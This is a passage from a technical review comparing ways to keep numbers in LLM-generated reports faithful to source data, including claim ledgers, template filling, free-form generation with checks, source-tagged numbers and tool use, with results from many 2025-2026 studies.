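A score near 100% follows from the design, since code prints the same ledger every time. A program that always printed the same sentence would also score 100%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the gap between the ledger and the hybrid template more informative, because code renders the text in both. But on the trials, the hybrid template was less reproducible than two methods without slots. The trial reports are short and contain few numbers, so there was less variation for slots to remove.

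In a test of the separate parts, reproducibility was already 85.0% for the brain reports and 90.3% for the trials when the model received the ledger but wrote all the numbers itself. Giving the model a fixed list of claims thus produced about 24 of the 37 points gained. The renderer, which uses code to insert the numbers, raised the scores to 98.0% and 100%. The auditor and policy controller hardly affected reproducibility, but they reduced overstated sentences in the brain reports from 1.40 to 0.75.

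The renderer still helps because models don't reliably keep to a list. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of claims and asked for a text with all of them and nothing else. The lists averaged 12 to 50 claims, depending on the task. Even the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added or omitted something in more than 70% of the texts. These are 2024 models, and current ones probably do better.

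### Whether slot filling reduced made-up numbers

Slot filling reduced unmatched numbers but didn't eliminate them. The free-form brain reports contained 11 in total, and the slot-filled ones contained none. In the trial reports, the total fell from 213 to 89.

Many unmatched numbers were harmless, so Fan and colleagues examined them by hand for three of the methods. A made-up result here is a statistical value that isn't in the evidence record.

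| 800 trial reports per method | Unmatched numbers | Program misread the text | Harmless mismatch | Made-up result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 213 | 17 | 149 | 47 |
| Hybrid template | 89 | 14 | 55 | 20 |
| Claim-locked | 181 | 1 | 180 | 0 |

Slot filling reduced made-up results from 5.9 to 2.5 per 100 reports, and claim-locked reporting reduced them to zero. This evidence is more direct than the tests of SymGen, *FACTS* and HYVE, which didn't count made-up numbers in this way. Claim-locked reports had twice as many unmatched numbers as slot-filled ones, but all were harmless, so the raw counts can mislead.

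The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers sorted the numbers themselves for this method but not for the other four. A made-up value also passes the first check if it is within 5% of any number in the record. False matches are quite possible in the brain records because they contain many numbers. A real number attached to the wrong brain region passes too.

Slot filling also didn't make the brain reports better supported overall. Four members of the research team read matching excerpts without knowing which method had produced them, and counted any unsupported content, not only numbers. They found an average of 1.65 cases per report with free-form writing, 2.33 with the hybrid template and 0.53 with claim-locked reporting.

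In the brain reports, the post-hoc verifier's second model call raised the unmatched numbers per report to 0.90, compared with 0.55 for free-form generation. Fan and colleagues explain that the revision adds new content to a draft that already varies from run to run.

### Reversed directions

A report reverses the direction if, for example, it states that a drug raised blood pressure when the drug lowered it. For the audit, a reviewer read 120 reports per method, based on 30 trials, without knowing which method had produced each one. A second reviewer read 50 of the reports and agreed on 49.

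Among the reports with a clear direction, 14 of 117 free-form ones and 17 of 119 slot-filled ones reversed it. The difference is too small to show that slots made this error more common, but they clearly didn't prevent it. None of the 116 claim-locked reports reversed the direction.

That zero is partly by design, because the dataset supplies the correct direction, the ledger stores it and code prints it. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the system would get the direction right if it had to work it out from an article. Each trial also accounts for four reports per method, so a few confusing trials could have caused most of the reversals.

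Automatic fact checkers can miss these errors. FActScore, a common one, splits a text into single facts and checks each against the source. It gave a perfect score to a free-form report that reversed a trial's result, because the numbers in it were real. It also gave a zero to a claim-locked report that correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76. Claim-locked reports had the lowest average FActScore, 0.55, compared with 0.84 for free-form ones. The two examples don't show how much of that low average is undeserved.

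### Wording that overstates a true number

In the brain reports, slots reduced overstated sentences only from 2.95 to 2.25 per report. A warning in the prompt reduced them to 1.95, and claim-locked reporting reduced them to 0.75. The program that counts these sentences can be wrong, for example when a report denies that a link is causal. But the four reviewers' counts were similar, averaging 2.55 for free-form generation, 1.85 for the hybrid template and 0.60 for claim-locked reporting. The trial reports were too short to contain much overstatement with any method.

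Models also change the certainty of a finding when they only have to reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers as news. Another model judged whether each new version was more or less certain than the original. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, and 31.7% of its versions were more certain. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1% of cases, but only 15.1% of its versions were more certain, so most of its changes weakened the claim. The judgements are somewhat subjective, since people also agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain.

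Adding prompt instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty lowered the average share of changed sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction to preserve certainty made overstatements and understatements about equally common.

A summary can also overstate a result by applying it to too many people, such as by stating that a drug helps patients when the trial reported only that its participants improved. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion, compared with 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, or 80% when the prompt asked for accuracy. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts.

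Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, a setting at which the model nearly always picks the most probable token. Belem and colleagues, however, found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. The two studies measured different things in different models, but a developer can't count on temperature 0 to prevent overstatement.

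Scientists overstate results too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual checks that found misleading presentation in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that hadn't confirmed their hypothesis. An evidence record should therefore store a trial's results rather than its authors' conclusions, so that the ledger doesn't preserve any overstatement.

Unsupported claims may be a bigger problem than one-sided selection. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trials in free form. One person rated 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The rated summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims, 2.29 for accurate numbers and 2.71 for balanced selection. These averages are only a rough guide, given the single rater and small sample.

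### Which facts models select

A model's choice of facts can be fairly stable and still differ from what readers need. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured which claims 13 models kept when summarizing medical abstracts, scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. Repeated runs of the same model agreed well, at 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the models' choices only weakly matched experts' views of what was important. The best model in the study was GPT-4o, so current models may match experts' views better.

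Even a summary with all the important facts can be one-sided. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other had the model represent an institution with a goal such as increasing enrolment. The second prompt hardly affected which facts the models included, and about 99% of both kinds still appeared.

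It did affect the order and the wording. When a favourable and an unfavourable fact both appeared, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often. All 12 models also shifted their wording in the institution's favour, such as by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A ledger can ensure that a cost appears, but if the model writes the sentence around it, the wording can still play down the cost.

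### What a fixed ledger costs

Claim-locked reporting used the fewest resources of the four methods for which Fan and colleagues measured time and token use. The table lists the methods from least to most resource-intensive, with the median time and the tokens per report for the brain reports with DeepSeek.

| Method | Seconds per report | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-locked | 77.3 | 12,482 | 4,209 |
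| Free-form | 111.9 | 20,603 | 5,432 |
| Hybrid template | 123.9 | 21,213 | 7,069 |
| Post-hoc verifier | 295.2 | 44,434 | 16,687 |

These figures don't include the work of writing the rules. Each new subject needs its own claim types, list of valid names, risk tags and patterns for the auditor to look for. Someone has to know, for instance, that a group label based on BMI isn't independent of BMI. This work may be worthwhile for a hospital that issues the same kind of report every week, but not for a question asked once.

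The rules also don't yet cover trials that found no clear difference. The test included only trials in which an outcome had significantly increased or decreased. Results that show no clear difference would need a separate neutral state in the ledger, with wording that doesn't suggest the treatment worked. These results are common in medicine, and authors are tempted to present them misleadingly.

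If nobody has defined a type of claim in the ledger, no report will include it. Suppose a company's ledger covers revenue by region but has no claim for the loss of a major customer. Every report will omit the loss, and reproducibility will still be 100%. A free-form model that sees all the data might mention it in some runs. Fan and colleagues didn't measure whether the reports contained everything a reader needed.

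*ProCARE* (October 2026), a system for medical studies, checks each claim individually. The report generator has to attach a certificate to each claim, linking the claim to a result and to the code behind that result. The system admits the claim only if the links hold and its rules allow the wording. It removes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations. This may be more flexible than a ledger, but someone still has to write the rules about wording.

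A reproducible answer can also be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each question ten times. One task was to pick the top 20 genes from a group of borderline cases. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave the same answer every time, but its overlap with the correct list was only 0.14, or about 5 genes out of 20. Gemini 3 was equally consistent and got the whole list right. Claude Opus 4.5 found no correct genes even in the easiest task and made up 20 identifiers per run in another, which suggests it may not have received the table properly.

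The ledger also depends on the analysis before it. According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which used only one dataset, models that analyse data themselves can reach different results from the same data and settings, probably because they prepare the data differently. If a model does the analysis, the ledger will preserve whichever result the model happened to get, and every report will repeat it.

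Finally, the model has little left to do. Fan and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that uses fixed connecting sentences and no model. Such a system would produce the same text from the same input every time and couldn't add overstated sentences of its own. The model presumably makes the text read more smoothly, but Fan and colleagues didn't ask readers whether it does.

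## Free-form generation with the data in the prompt, 2025 to 2026

Claim-locked reporting leaves the model little to do. The opposite approach is to put the data in the prompt, let a strong model write the whole report, and check the numbers afterwards.

When the data is in the prompt, developers don't have to write templates, queries or rules. The model can check whether the North is ahead before it writes "led by", and it can mention the loss of a major customer that no ledger covers. It may also reveal mistakes in the data. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), models extracted measurements from research articles, and their answers exposed several errors in the reference dataset that a filling step would have copied into every report.

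Whether filling templates is worth the extra work therefore depends on how often current models get a value wrong when the correct one is in the prompt.

### Answering from memory is a different test

Many published hallucination rates come from *closed-book* tests, in which the model answers from memory without any data. In *FAITH*, a benchmark based on company accounts, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors in such tests from *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict data in the prompt. They consider intrinsic hallucinations more relevant to finance, where the figures are often recent or private.

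Comparing template filling with closed-book generation, where the model has to recall values from memory, would greatly overstate the benefit of filling. The models that Born and colleagues tested often made up medical codes from memory, but almost never did so when the prompt listed candidate codes. Most of that improvement comes from supplying the data, which can also be done with free-form generation.

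Even when the data is in the prompt, a model can replace a supplied value with one it learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models sets of one to nine facts, some of them altered, and asked them to turn each set into a few sentences. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historical date, 1620. Such cases were rare, and altered facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

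### Error rates on facts, accounts and reports

With so few facts, large models made few mistakes. The two largest in the test, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, added unsupported information in about 0.6% to 0.7% of their outputs, compared with 4% to 13% for the three smallest. Another model, Kimi K3, judged the outputs slightly more leniently than human annotators did. But the test also included Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, so large models may make fewer errors in English.

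Company accounts are harder. In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues hid one number at a time in sentences from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. The model had to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. This input averaged about 12,800 characters and 19 tables. An answer was correct if it had the right unit and its value matched after rounding. Of 2,406 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Claude's published scores by question type imply only about 92% overall, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.

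In a smaller set of 300 numbers, financial experts decided which ones the model could work out and what each required. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Read one cell (212) | Compare periods or categories (58) | Combine two measures (22) | Several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
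| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

Even when the answer was in a single cell, the three strongest models got 3% to 6% wrong. This probably overstates how often they would miscopy a number in a report. They had to work out which cell fitted someone else's sentence, whereas a model writing its own report can choose a figure first. Some errors were also in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". On the other hand, the annual reports are public, so the models may have remembered some of the answers.

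Filling templates from a database wouldn't have prevented all of these errors. In one case, a fund bought 90% of a venture that owned a shopping centre worth $62.1 million. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both calculated 90% of that figure, $55.9 million, and left out the mortgage. The fund had paid $20.2 million. A placeholder with the same formula would also have printed $55.9 million.

Newer models seem to do better, though on a different task. In the test on research articles, GPT-5.5 extracted 99.5% of the binding measurements correctly, and the three best models averaged 97.1%. They also returned many values they weren't asked for, which a researcher would have to check.

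A model with high average accuracy can still do very badly on a few reports. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested models on 49 ultrasound reports with 185 fields each. Filling in a field that the report didn't mention counted as an error. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, was also the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, or about 13 fields per report.

The highest error rate is for entire reports. In *MM-ReportBench*, Lin and Tang (2026) had 20 models use tables averaging 21,200 cells to write reports with charts. They checked 200 reports by hand and found numerical hallucinations in 38.5%. Many of the wrong values were off by a factor of ten or came from another column.

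That figure is the share of reports with at least one error. An error rate of 1.6% per number would produce it if each report contained 30 numbers and errors were independent. The figure also combines copying errors with calculation errors, and strong models with weak ones. Fan and colleagues' free-form trial reports were much shorter and contained about six made-up results per 100 reports.

### Long and repetitive data

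Frontier models still make mistakes when copying long lists. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro by giving them lists of 200 to 500 data points and asking for the same points as a Python list. It also tested them on strings that used only two distinct symbols. All three models made errors on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer ones.

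Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive data, such as measurements that rise and fall in regular waves. They think a model copies partly by tracking its position and partly by searching the source for the text it has just written and continuing from there. If a series contains 12.1, 12.4 in dozens of places, the model can easily continue from the wrong one. Accuracy fell when they made strings more repetitive while keeping their length the same.

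*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) supports this explanation. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 returned empty output for 112 repetitive strings but for no random ones. Business data is often repetitive, for example when a column is mostly zeros or the same few prices.

Repetition can't be the only cause, though, because Haque and colleagues saw the same failure with long decimals that hardly repeat. Their results also show that performance on short lists is a poor guide to performance on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B included 99.7% of the numbers on average with lists of 100, but only 23% with lists of 300 and 1.5% with lists of 500.

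Large forms and long texts cause similar problems. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested frontier models on turning PDF documents into JSON, and none produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. Singh and colleagues found that the best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on short texts but only 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which are much longer. Their scoring was strict, giving no credit for a correct list in the wrong order, and they turned reasoning off where they could.

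Longer data doesn't always cause problems for a strong model. Without HYVE, GPT-5 answered nearly all the questions about JSON data correctly, although its line charts were much worse. An answer usually needs one value, while a chart needs hundreds.

### How fine-tuning made invented figures more common

Companies often fine-tune a small model on their own kind of document because it is cheap to run and learns the house style. Li and Liu (2026) found in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* that such fine-tuning can greatly increase the number of made-up figures.

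One version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, was trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing. A second was trained on the same examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both new versions then summarised 240 short financial texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from company filings. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some of these had percentages.

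A program searched the summaries for unsupported content at three levels of detectability:

- *Overt*: an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A simple pattern search finds these.
- *Covert-explicit*: a number without a currency, such as "1011 million", which the program has to compare with the source.
- *Covert-implicit*: a claim that implies a quantity without giving one, such as "maintained stable debt levels". Checking it requires some understanding of the text.

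The table shows the share of summaries that the program flagged at each level.

| Model | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8% for the last model, without explaining the difference.

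The model trained on financial writing put "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries, whatever the source text was about. The other version put "USD 1011 million" in 50% of its summaries. One source text reported that data centre revenue had risen by 142% but gave no dollar amounts. The model trained on financial writing summarised this as revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

Li and Liu think the models had learned that a financial summary should contain revenue, growth and cash flow, and supplied memorised figures when the source had none. They call this *template injection*, but the term is unrelated to templates filled by code.

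The overall rates are not very reliable, because the program also flagged correct content. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of filings that contained amounts, although the model had copied those amounts correctly. The texts without amounts give a fairer comparison, because any amount in their summaries must be made up. For these texts, the program flagged an overt amount in 0.8% of summaries from the original model, 96.7% after training on financial writing, and 90.0% when the training also included the calculation exercises.

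The study tested only one small, old model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning usually has this effect. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar but smaller decline in a different kind of model, from about 14 faithful outputs in 30 to 8. By contrast, Chen and Ou's fine-tuning made a small model quote parents much more accurately. The training examples probably matter a lot, because a model never learns to leave out a cash flow figure if every example contains one.

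With template filling, such a model would write a placeholder for a missing field, and the software could report an error when it found no value, provided it also rejected figures written directly into the template.

### Searching the source for every number

Having a program look up each number from the text in its source takes the least computation of any check on free-form text. *Nomad* (2026), a system that explores data and writes reports about it, does this without a model. Its program extracts the numbers from each section of a report, searches for them in the cited sources, and scores each one according to where it appears.

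Such a search would catch the made-up 4,821,350 for the North, but it would accept the South's 3,967,120 if the text gave that as the North's figure. It might also reject the correct gap between the regions, 845,230, unless the program tries sums and differences too. Each extra calculation makes it more likely that a wrong number will match by chance.

Accidental matches are common with small numbers. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared the figures in official and machine-written situation reports on three storms with a stream of source material. Reviewers checked 25 matches from each kind of report. They found that 24 were genuine in the machine-written reports, but only 4 were in the official reports, where the other 21 were coincidences.

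A made-up number can also match the source by coincidence in the same way. If a source contains 40 of the 90 possible two-digit numbers, a random two-digit number has a 44% chance of passing. A random seven-digit revenue figure would almost never pass. The search therefore works much better for account balances than for ages or percentages.

### Numbers that carry their source

A stricter check requires the model to write the identifier of a source record with each number. Solatorio (2025) proposes this in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* for statistics such as those of the World Bank, where he works. Code looks up the record, compares its value with the model's number, and marks the number as verified if they agree.

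Each application sets its own rules for when a number matches the record. If the record gives economic growth of 5.7%, a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers accepts 6%, while a rule for drug doses might require an exact match. Another can allow small differences if the number follows "about". A number without an identifier gets no mark, even if it is correct. The page adds the marks, so a model can't fake one by writing a tick.

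This check works like a placeholder, except that the model writes both the value and the reference. The following cases show how this duplication can be useful. In each, the model is writing about the North's revenue of 4,812,350. The search uses only the number, and the filling step uses only the reference.

| Reference and number | Search for the number | Check against the reference | Filling step |
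|---|---|---|---|
| North, 4,821,350 | Finds the error | Finds the error | Prints the correct figure |
| North, 3,967,120 | Misses the error | Finds the error | Prints the correct figure |
| South, 3,967,120 | Misses the error | Misses the error | Prints the South's figure |
| South, 4,812,350 | Accepts the correct number | Warns about the wrong reference | Prints the South's figure |

In the last case, the model copied the right number but named the wrong record. The check reveals the conflict, whereas filling would replace the correct number with a wrong one. Filling is better in the first two cases because it produces the correct figure without a warning or another attempt. Neither method helps if the reference and the number are both wrong in the same way.

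The check takes almost no time, since each number needs only one lookup. Its main weakness is that the model may leave out the identifiers. The numbers then appear without a mark, and readers have to notice that it is missing. Solatorio also warns that readers may take a mark as proof that the whole sentence is true.

### Declared constraints

Lee, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Integrity Constraints*, suggest that developers declare checks in the database query that calls the model. Ordinary databases already have rules of this kind, for example that an order must belong to an existing customer. Their example, which they developed with Rhode Island Hospital, extracts test results from patient records and summarises each patient's history. In simplified form, two of the checks might read:

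```
ASSERT lab_results GROUNDED
ASSERT history GROUNDED AND LENGTH(history) < 1000
```

`GROUNDED` means different things in these two lines. The laboratory results should be an exact extract, so code checks that the text occurs in the patient's record. The history is a summary in new words, so another model judges whether it agrees with the record. If a check fails, the system tries again up to a set number of times. After that it can cancel the query, drop the patient from the results, or carry on with the faulty output.

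The exact check catches any altered digit in an extract, but it accepts last year's test results if they are in the same record. A further check, in which a model judges whether the extract is relevant, might catch this. A range check would reject a dose of 5,000 mg, but not a dose of 50 mg that should have been 5 mg, if 5 mg and 50 mg are both normal doses of that drug.

Checks that rely on a model need an extra call each time and are less dependable. Claude Opus 5, the best judge that Kochelka and colleagues tested, exactly matched people's faithfulness scores in only about 70% of cases. Lee and colleagues present a design but don't report how many errors it would catch.

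### Tools for calculation

Giving the model a calculator, a database or a programming language deals with arithmetic errors. The better evidence for this comes from the earlier tests with difficult sums and with JSON data, where using code led to large improvements. In Lin and Tang's tests, DeepSeek-R1 with a tool for running code scored highest overall, at 68.9 out of 100, compared with 66.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that small difference may be due to the models rather than the tool.

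However, the model usually still copies the tool's result into the text. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that queries a database and writes a report with references to its queries. One of the researchers checked 50 numerical claims from 18 reports. None of the queries was clearly wrong, but five claims didn't match the results they cited, even though the system included a fact-checking step.

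With only 50 claims, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence for filling. The correct number was in the result of a query the model had already named, so code could have inserted it.

### When each approach makes sense

For a short text with a few values, free-form generation with a strong model and a number search is probably good enough. Large models make few errors on such tasks, and filling a template can introduce errors even where the model would have copied the number correctly. Up to 0.5% of SymGen's references were wrong, and about 6% of the *FACTS* summaries that people checked had a wrong query result.

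Code should copy lists of several hundred values, because frontier models from 2026 still can't do this reliably and a number search doesn't detect missing values. For between about ten and a hundred values, there is little evidence, and the results depend heavily on the model. A developer can find out with fairly little effort whether a model is reliable in this range by having it write a few hundred reports from tables with known values and comparing the numbers automatically.

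Code should calculate totals, averages and growth rates, whatever the input length. Inserting the calculated values then takes little extra work and avoids the errors found in *DataSTORM*'s reports. The case for filling templates is also stronger with small or fine-tuned models, which make many more mistakes even on short inputs.

The number of reports matters as well. Suppose a bank sends out 100,000 statements with ten figures each, and the model gets one figure in a thousand wrong. About 1,000 figures will be wrong, which is unacceptable for account balances. An analyst who asks for one summary with ten figures has about a 1% chance of getting one with an error, and can check the important figures by hand.
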